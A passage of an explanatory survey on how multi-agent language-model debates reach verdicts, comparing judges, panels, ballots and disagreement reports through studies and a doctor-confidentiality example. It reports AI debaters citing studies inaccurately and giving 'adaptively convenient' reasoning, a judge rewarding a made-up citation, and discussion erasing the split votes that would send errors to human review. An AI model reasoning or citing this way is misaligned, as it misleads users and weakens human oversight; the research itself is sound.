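Under forced consensus, judges who held the minority view after the debate changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Requiring consensus forces some judges to change, but minority judges also changed more often when agreement was optional (25.1% versus 8.2%). In those optional cases, minority judges who were right abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it 17.7% of the time.

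Panels that only voted were 53.8% accurate, or 55.3% when more confident judges got more weight. Both kinds of voting panel were significantly more accurate than panels forced to agree.

Discussion helped when the judges differed more. In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models. Carro and colleagues did not test separate voting with mixed panels, so a simple vote might have done as well as discussion.

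Weighted voting worked best for people, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Most of this gain came from the debate. The individuals whose answers went into the votes were right about 61% of the time after reading it, so combining their answers added roughly 4 points. Weighting by confidence was useful because people who were at least 75% sure were right 74% of the time. Discussing the case did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

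### How discussion removes disagreement

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven developers judged whether short computer programs were correct, first separately and then in rounds of discussion where they read one another's verdicts and excerpts of their reasoning. On 291 programs, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

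Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and the judges were split on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, all by unanimous verdict. Sending every split decision to a person for checking would have caught two thirds of the errors before the discussion and none after it.

The judges' arguments seem to have contributed little to the increase in unanimity. Shu found that asking the judges to reconsider without showing them anyone else's verdict produced 79.6% of the increase, and showing them the other verdicts without any reasons produced 91.5%. When the displayed verdicts were random, 89.5% of the judges who changed their minds moved toward the random majority.

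The errors that remained after the second look show that seven judges can each reconsider alone, reach the same answer, and all be wrong. Shu had to drop any program on which some judge's reply was unreadable, which happened most often on contested programs. The remaining 291 programs were therefore easier than average, and nobody knows how the judges would have settled the hardest cases.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* gives a mathematical account of when a small leaning grows into a consensus. It adapts a model that physicists use for magnets. Let the balance of a group be the share of members who favour one answer minus the share who favour the other, so that an even split is 0 and unanimity is 1 or −1. After each round:

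next balance = tanh(pull × current balance + leaning)

The function tanh is S-shaped and keeps the result between −1 and 1. The leaning is each member's own preference. The pull is how strongly members conform, multiplied by how many others they read and divided by the temperature. (The leaning is divided by the temperature too.)

With an invented leaning of 0.1 and no pull, the group splits about 55 to 45. With a pull of 0.5, it settles at about 60 to 40, and with a pull of 2, at about 98 to 2. The change happens around a pull of 1, suddenly in a very large group and more gradually in a panel-sized one. Above that point, a preference too weak to notice in a single judge can produce a nearly unanimous verdict.

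The paper tested the formula on groups of language models, using tasks with no correct answer, such as choosing between two letters or deciding whether Jane or John should get a certain job. The groups behaved much as the formula predicts. A trio of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 reached a weaker consensus than three copies of any one of them. The models saw only one another's choices, so the results may not fully apply to judges who exchange reasons.

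This helps explain the other experiments, because Carro and colleagues, like Shu, ran their judges from the leading developers at a temperature of zero, where the model predicts the strongest convergence. A higher temperature would preserve more disagreement, but it would do so by making each vote noisier, and it would not remove the judges' leaning. Collecting votes before any discussion preserves disagreement without adding noise.

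### What an exchange between judges does to their biases

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether an exchange between judges reduces four biases. They paired a judge with a critic whose prompt encouraged it to disagree, and checked whether the final verdict stayed the same when they made one of these changes:

- swapping the order of the two answers
- lengthening one answer
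- stating that most people preferred one answer
- asking the judges to reason through the task first

In every pairing tested, verdicts became less consistent on all four measures after the first round with the critic, and later rounds did not reverse the decline. When DeepSeek-V3 played both roles, 82.1% of its verdicts before the exchange were unaffected by a change of order, compared with 71.5% after one round. For a longer answer, the figure fell from 74.6% to 68.7%.

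Ma and colleagues interpret this as stronger bias. But their measure counts every changed verdict, and conversations can vary between runs, so some of the drop may be extra noise. A critic designed to ignore the order of the answers had the opposite effect. With GPT-4o mini as judge, consistency when the order changed was 83.1% after three rounds, up from the original 79.3%.

They also tested a meta-judge, which reads the separate verdicts of several judges and either picks one or writes its own. Its consistency was usually within about 2% of a single judge's, and it sometimes handled changes of order better when it had more verdicts to read. The drawback for a moral debate is that a meta-judge again gives the final decision to one model, which has its own leaning on the question.

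Giving judges different roles can also tilt the result. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) compared a single judge with a group in which strict and lenient judges had to agree on a score for subjective tasks. On average over six models, the single judge's scores were closer to people's. The group's agreed scores were much closer to the scores strict judges gave alone than to those lenient judges gave alone. When the judges had the same role, the problem largely disappeared.

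A moral panel could have a similar problem if one persona is firmer than the others. A duty-based judge told never to excuse a broken promise may refuse to change its verdict while a care-based judge looks for common ground, so the agreed verdict would reflect the firmer prompt. This extrapolates from the study, which concerned scores rather than moral views.

### What can a panel show when there is no answer key?

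Calculating the effective number of votes requires knowing which verdicts are errors. Suppose two judges rule for disclosure in all of 100 dilemmas. If disclosure is right in half of them, the judges make the same 50 mistakes, and the correlation between their errors is 1. If disclosure is right in all of them, neither judge errs, and the correlation is undefined. The verdicts are identical in both cases, so a user can't work out from them alone how many independent votes the panel has.

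A researcher can still measure shared leaning, which is how far the judges favour the same side before they read a debate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each judge rules for disclosure in 70% of dilemmas that people find evenly balanced. If the judges' votes are otherwise independent, a majority of three will rule for disclosure in 78% of them and a majority of nine in 90%. If the judges always vote alike, the figure stays at 70%. The panel gets no closer to an even split in either case, and its verdicts become more one-sided as the votes become more independent.

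A panel can do more to correct tendencies that differ between judges. Self-preference is the clearest case, as Verga and colleagues found. Only some of the five judges Soumik tested rewarded padding, so voting might reduce that bias, but all five preferred formatted text. GPT-4.1 was more lenient on the online dilemmas described earlier than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were. A panel of the three would be less lenient than GPT-4.1 alone, though that would not show whether GPT-4.1 had been too lenient.

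Some evidence suggests that model judges share leanings on questions where people differ. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five models and three people rate answers to cultural questions. On the quality of the answers, models agreed with people 88% as well as the people agreed with one another. On two criteria that were more subjective, the figures were 58% and 66%, and the models agreed more with each other than with people.

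*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found something similar in law exams. Three human examiners gave comparable marks to most answers, and so did 26 models. On a few answers, one examiner gave a 1 or 2 and the others gave between 6 and 8, because they read the question differently. The models did not split between the two readings as the examiners had. A user who saw only the models' marks might not have realized that experts disagreed.

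Researchers can compare a panel's answers with the whole range of human answers instead of one correct answer. Li and colleagues did this with the sentence task, where a hundred people had labelled each item. The 32 models matched the human range of answers as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the collection. They calculated that adding more models with the same properties would never raise this number above 4.

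Researchers could make the same comparison for moral dilemmas if enough people answered each one, but the result would depend on whom they asked. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 for three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 for five crowdworkers. Doctors and patients might differ as much as these two groups on the confidentiality question, and neither is the obvious standard.

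Correcting a shared leaning requires knowing its direction. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes 14 judges that were too willing to approve other models' work. Majority voting reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting any output if at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. That rule worked because the judges approved too much, which the researchers knew from human labels. If most of a panel leans toward disclosure, letting four judges block it would make silence more likely, but no labels exist to show whether that would be an improvement.

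In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky argue that a single judge can also distort the average score, whatever the size of the panel, if it fails in a consistent direction, such as by refusing to engage with a sensitive topic. They recommend a type of average that limits the influence of extreme scores. On a panel judging moral questions, an extreme score might come from a broken judge or from the only one that takes a certain duty seriously, so someone should read the judge's reasons before discounting the score.

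### Who gets a seat on the panel?

A designer who can't correct a shared leaning might try to balance it by giving each judge a different moral view, but then has to decide which views count. Suppose the question is whether the doctor may warn the partner if the patient still refuses after two weeks. Each of these invented panels looks balanced.

| How the designer chose the panel | Judges for warning her | Judges for silence | Result |
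|---|---|---|---|
| Three ethical theories | Consequentialist, care ethicist | Duty-based ethicist | Warn her, 2 to 1 |
| Three people in the case | Partner | Patient, doctor | Keep silent, 2 to 1 |
| Theories, with two kinds of consequentialist | Act consequentialist, care ethicist | Rule consequentialist, duty-based ethicist | Tie, 2 to 2 |

In the last panel, the act consequentialist looks at the results of this one decision, which would probably protect the partner. The rule consequentialist asks which rule would have the best results if all doctors followed it, and worries that patients would avoid testing. Whether the panel reaches a verdict depends on whether these are counted as two views or as two versions of one view.

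Choosing equal numbers of judges who lean each way doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that both answers deserve equal support. That is reasonable for a close dilemma but not for the question of whether a judge may take a bribe. If the panel has an odd number of seats, the last judge added decides every case where the others split evenly.

Since any panel builds in such a choice, the user needs to see how the votes fell. "The panel concluded that the doctor should warn the partner" could describe a vote of 2 to 1 or 9 to 0. A fuller report might read:

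Two of the three judges would warn the partner if the patient still refused. The duty-based judge disagreed because the patient had not released the doctor from the promise. Each judge gave the same answer as before reading the debate.

A reader who puts more weight on promises can now see which judge shares that priority and what the disagreement is about. The last sentence also shows that the debate changed nobody's verdict. If eight of nine judges favoured disclosure both before and after the debate, the vote mostly repeats their starting positions. If only three still favour it afterward, the debate moved five judges against their leaning, which is better evidence that something in the transcript mattered, whether a sound argument or an appealing style.

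A report of a panel's votes should give the votes the judges cast before they confer. In Shu's experiment, a single round of discussion would have turned most split votes into unanimous ones. The report should also name the base model and persona behind each vote, because three personas on one base model may share a leaning that isn't in their prompts.

Even then, the split depends on who is on the panel, as the table shows, so a 2-to-1 vote for disclosure does not mean that disclosure has a two-thirds chance of being right or that two thirds of people would support it. If the designer had asked the three people in the case, the same kind of report would have shown two votes for silence.

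## Can a debate reach a conclusion without a judge?

A debate system can count positions instead of asking a judge to assess them. In a ballot, the debaters choose from a list of options after the exchange, and a debater may vote for an option it argued against. A majority vote over final answers needs no separate ballot, because a program counts the debaters' answers from the last round. The system can also report the remaining disagreement, setting out the final positions without choosing between them.

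Counting final answers is simple on a multiple-choice question, but the confidentiality debate ends with three debaters holding three positions, so each position gets one vote. The designer could instead ask the debaters to rank the positions. The consequentialist would probably put silence last, and the duty-based ethicist would probably put an immediate warning last, so both would rank the care ethicist's proposal second. That proposal would then beat each of the others by two votes to one, although nobody has changed their mind.

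A system can also weight each vote by how confident the debater says it is. Tillmann describes a comparison in which weighted votes did slightly better than equal votes once the researchers had calibrated the stated confidence. On a moral question, such weights would favour any persona whose prompt makes it sound certain, so equal votes are safer.

### Six moral views and 32 ventilators

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) presents ADEPT, a program that ends moral debates by secret ballot. In its test case, an English health region expects 58 patients to need ventilators within three days but has only 32. Six personas must recommend one of four policies. Each persona writes an opening statement and a rebuttal, then votes and gives a reason.

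The voters read one another's speeches but not one another's votes. A summarizer writes a one-page account only after the ballot, so it cannot affect the result, though it can influence a reader who skips the transcript.

Zohny ran the debate twice. For the second debate, a duty-based ethicist and a legal adviser replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist.

| Policy | Votes in the first debate | Votes in the second debate |
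|---|---|---|
| Rank patients by chance of survival, reassess them every 48 hours, and move ventilators away from those who get worse | Nurse, consequentialist | None |
| Rank patients by chance of survival, and settle ties for the last ventilator by a lottery that favours people from deprived areas and health workers | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal adviser |
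| Allocate ventilators once, and never move one from a patient who still benefits | None | Virtue ethicist, duty-based ethicist |
| Add points for essential workers, and allow ventilators to be moved | None | None |

The policy with the lottery won by four votes to two both times, but only the disability-rights advocate supported it in both debates. Three of the four personas who stayed on the panel changed their votes. (The paper's abstract counts four changed positions.)

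The legal adviser argued that no English authority supports withdrawing a ventilator solely to give it to someone else. This may have influenced the nurse and the consequentialist, who both abandoned the policy of moving ventilators. The consequentialist now counted lost public trust, lawsuits and harm to staff against that policy.

The consequentialist's figures are hard to reconcile. In the first debate, it estimated that moving ventilators would save six to nine more people than leaving them in place. In the second, it estimated that the lottery policy would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, or about one person even if all 58 patients would otherwise have lived. The estimates could cover different periods, but Zohny also found no clear explanation for the new calculation and called the reasoning "adaptively convenient".

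The lottery policy won both debates, but the panel's views shifted more than that result shows. The policy's text does not mention moving ventilators, though its supporters took it to rule that out. On their reading, the panel opposed moving ventilators by four to two in the first debate and by six to nothing in the second. A vote on that question alone would have shown the panel becoming unanimous. The paper's description of the winner as "a lottery system" could also mislead readers, because the lottery would decide only who gets the last ventilator in a tie.

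OpenAI's o3 played every voter in both debates, so the six votes come from one model under different instructions and may share its leanings, just as the judges on a panel can share errors. Zohny acknowledges that the steady majority could reflect o3's own inclination toward policies that seem fair or uncontroversial. A researcher could test this by asking o3 to choose a policy several times without a persona or a debate, and by giving the same personas to another base model.

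Two debates are also too few to show that the new panel members caused the changes. The model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some votes might have changed even if Zohny had rerun the first panel.

A ballot has no step for checking the debaters' claims. In the first debate, the care ethicist cited two studies on moral distress and public confidence, and Zohny found both attributions inaccurate. A judge might have caught these errors, although CHAL's judge gave a high score to an argument that cited an apparently made-up study.

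### Voting with and without a debate

On questions with known answers, researchers can measure what debate adds to a vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested groups of five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. In one condition, the copies answered separately and a program took the majority answer. In others, the copies read one another's answers and revised their own before the vote, or a central model combined the answers in each round. The table shows average accuracy.

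| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Two rounds with a central model | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting without debate did best for both models, so most of the benefit often credited to debate came from having several answers. The central model, which acts as an arbiter in every round, did worse than a single copy working alone. A larger model might combine answers better.

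The results vary by subject. Much of the average gap for Qwen comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time without a debate and 76% after one. On medical questions, debate did slightly better than voting without it, by 80.5% to 79.4%, and by 84.2% to 82.4% when the copies had personas such as a doctor and a psychologist. These differences are small, but they suggest that debate may be more useful when personas bring different considerations.

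Choi and colleagues explain the main result with a simpler form of the belief model described earlier, in which every answer a debater reads has the same weight. Suppose a debater has three units of belief in the right answer and two in a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It reads an answer from a peer with the same beliefs and adds one unit to whichever answer the peer gave. Its belief in the right answer has a 60% chance of rising to four units out of six (67%) and a 40% chance of falling to three out of six (50%), so on average it stays at 60%.

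Discussion can therefore change one debater's view a lot without making the group more accurate on average. In the experiments, too, the debaters' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. A majority vote does improve the result. By Condorcet's theorem, if five independent debaters are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time.

In this model, debaters count answers and ignore reasons. But if good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, average belief will move toward the right answer. A vote, like a panel of judges, favours whichever answer is most common at the start, right or wrong.

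### What does a judge add?

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compared voting with a judge whose power was limited. If the debaters disagreed after the first round, the judge, GPT-5-mini, scored each argument from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, such as factual grounding and handling of counterarguments. The debaters then revised their arguments and the judge scored them again. The judge's choice stood only if the same answer had the highest average score both times. Otherwise, the system used a majority vote.

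Here are the results for three debaters on MMLU, the general knowledge test, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

| Debaters' base model | Majority vote | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.2% | 91.2% |

The judge, GPT-5-mini, clearly helped only the weakest debaters. It may have identified their better arguments, as Bilgin and colleagues suggest. But it answered 90.8% of these questions correctly on its own, so it may instead have given higher scores to answers it could already identify as correct. A user with access to that judge would have done better to ask it directly.

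On factual questions, a judge's prior leaning can improve the result because the leaning is usually correct. In the confidentiality debate, it would only raise the scores of whichever side the judge already favoured.

The evidence from legal questions is mixed. *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) compared debates between advocates with and without a judge model. On contract questions, the judge improved accuracy in all three setups that used the same model for every role, so the gain probably did not depend on a more knowledgeable judge. In Bilgin and colleagues' test on contracts, however, adding the judge to three debaters changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +2.6 percentage points, and two of the four base models did better in that test with no debate.

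A judge may be useful in debates about contracts because it can check whether an advocate has applied a rule correctly. Parts of the confidentiality question are similar. If a professional code allows disclosure only after the doctor has urged the patient to speak, a judge can check whether each proposal meets that condition. The code would not settle whether the condition is morally right.

### When does it matter little who judges?

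In one experiment, changing which debater served as judge made no significant difference to the share of harmful final responses. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models discuss how to respond to harmful requests, and one of the debaters then selected the final response.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the exchange, not the judge, drove the result. Their judge also had little room to impose a view. They prompted it to choose a response "based on majority and adequacy", so it partly counted votes. By the last round, the debaters had read and often adopted one another's refusals. If all three responses were refusals, any choice received the same score.

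The main set contained only 37 requests, so one changed outcome would move the result by almost three percentage points. The test could therefore have missed a modest difference between judges. All three models had also learned to refuse harmful requests, though some did so more reliably than others, so swapping them as judges could not show how strongly that shared leaning affects the verdict.

The choice of judge should therefore matter least when the debaters have already converged, when the prompt requires the judge to side with the majority, or when the remaining answers lead to the same action. The confidentiality debate meets none of these conditions. None of its three positions has majority support, and the partner may learn of the infection today, in two weeks or never, depending on which position the judge selects.

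### Leanings that remain without a judge

Debaters can develop a shared bias through discussion alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first rated the dilemmas alone. Then two or three copies discussed them for six rounds without a judge, and were told to work toward a shared judgment.

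In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to save five, groups were more accepting of the harm than models working alone, with about 1.8 times the odds of a higher rating. In dilemmas with less direct harm, such as flipping a switch, ratings did not change significantly. All six models shifted in the same direction, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

Human groups show a similar shift, which one study attributes to closer attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found that the reasons for the shift seemed to vary between models. Some of the models' shift could also come from answering repeatedly, since models often change an answer when simply asked to reconsider.

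The finding does not fit the belief model from *Debate or Vote*, in which discussion causes no drift on average. It also differs from ADEPT, where the second panel unanimously opposed taking ventilators from patients who might still benefit. The two experiments used different dilemmas, and only ADEPT assigned moral views, so the direction of any drift may depend on which agents take part. Breaking a patient's confidence is less direct than pushing someone, and it is unclear whether the confidentiality debate would drift toward disclosure.

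The outcome of a debate can also follow the leaning of the model that changes its verdict least. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, pairs of models had up to four rounds to agree on each of 1,000 everyday dilemmas. When both models answered at the same time, some models revised their first verdicts far more often than others.

| Pair | Revision rates |
|---|---|
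| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed but later agreed on 290 dilemmas. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates, so at least 284 of those agreements must have matched its first answer. It therefore decided nearly every dispute that ended in agreement, even though nobody had appointed it as judge. It was also the model most inclined to clear the person who had posted the dilemma.

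Models that changed their verdicts often changed their reasons too. GPT-4.1 put more weight on personal autonomy and honest communication than Claude and Gemini did. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often cited personal liberty values that only GPT-4.1 had used in the first round. Someone reading only the final statements would see two models agreeing for similar reasons and could easily miss that one had followed the other.

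GPT-4.1 adopted the other model's verdict much more readily when the models answered in turn. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude ended in the first round when Claude went first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 tended to accept a verdict it saw before giving its own, but rarely gave up one it had already stated. The speaking order can therefore change which side the same pair of models favours.

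Changing the prompt did not remove these differences. When the researchers told the models to value agreement as much as correctness, all three revised more often, but they did not agree more often, and GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and newer models may behave differently.

A secret ballot would stop debaters from copying each other's votes, but not from following a position they had read in the speeches. Recording each debater's choice before and after the debate would show who changed position and whose position they moved toward. If debaters have assigned personas, the designer should also record the base model's initial choice without the persona, to see where the prompt and the model's own leaning favor the same choice.

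### Closing the confidentiality debate in four ways

Suppose the three debaters have finished, and the designer can choose how to close the debate. The results below are invented.

A ranked **ballot** might produce this conclusion:

The debaters considered keeping silent, warning the patient's partner immediately, or helping the patient first and warning her if he still refuses. The third option beat each of the others by two votes to one. Only the duty-based ethicist preferred silence to it, and only the consequentialist preferred an immediate warning. The same base model cast all three votes.

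The user learns how three chosen perspectives divide over three chosen options. This is useful to a designer who wants to repeat the debate with different perspectives, as Zohny did, and see which coalitions change. It is a poor guide to what the doctor should do, because the designer could change the winner by adding a voter or splitting an option in two.

A **judge** might write:

The care ethicist made the best case because the other debaters did not explain why the doctor should act before offering help. The judge also favoured the care ethicist's proposal in nine of ten trials without a transcript.

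A single judge is most useful when the user wants feedback on the arguments. A student preparing for a debate could learn that a speech never answered the objection about testing. A single judge also suits factual disputes, where the user can measure its accuracy on similar questions. Its verdict is weak as an answer to the moral question, because it would probably have given the same verdict without the debate.

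A **panel** of five judges on different base models might report:

Before reading the debate, two of the five judges chose the care ethicist's proposal, two chose silence and one chose an immediate warning. After reading it, three chose the care ethicist's proposal, one chose silence and one chose an immediate warning. The judges did not confer.

A panel suits someone who has hundreds of dilemmas and wants to find the ones that need human attention. A split vote is a reason to send a case to a person, although a unanimous vote does not prove that the case is easy.

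A **report of disagreement** might read:

All three debaters want the doctor to urge the patient to tell his partner. They disagree about whether and when the doctor may warn her. The consequentialist would warn her without waiting for the patient to refuse, because she is at risk now. The care ethicist would warn her after an agreed deadline. The duty-based ethicist would never warn her without the patient's permission. Evidence about how often disclosure discourages testing could change the consequentialist's view, but not the duty-based ethicist's.

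This closing suits the doctor, or an ethics committee advising the doctor, because they have to make the decision and explain it. They can look up the evidence on testing and decide for themselves how much weight a promise deserves. They also need the debaters' original statements, since whoever writes the report can still slant it.

| Closing | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot | Comparing how different casts divide on the same options | The designer chooses the voters and the options |
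| Judge | Feedback on arguments, or questions with checkable answers | One model's leaning may decide the result |
| Panel | Sorting many cases and finding those that need human review | The judges may share a leaning |
| Report of disagreement | Advising a person who must make the decision | It gives no decision, and its author can slant it |

A system that must act without a person needs a rule for choosing what to do when the debaters disagree. The designer should fix that rule, along with the options and the voters, before seeing how the debate turns out. In the confidentiality case, the rule could be to take no irreversible step while the debaters disagree. That would rule out warning the partner today, because a warning can't be taken back. The rule would therefore favor the debaters who oppose a warning, even though waiting could also do irreversible harm by exposing her to an infection.
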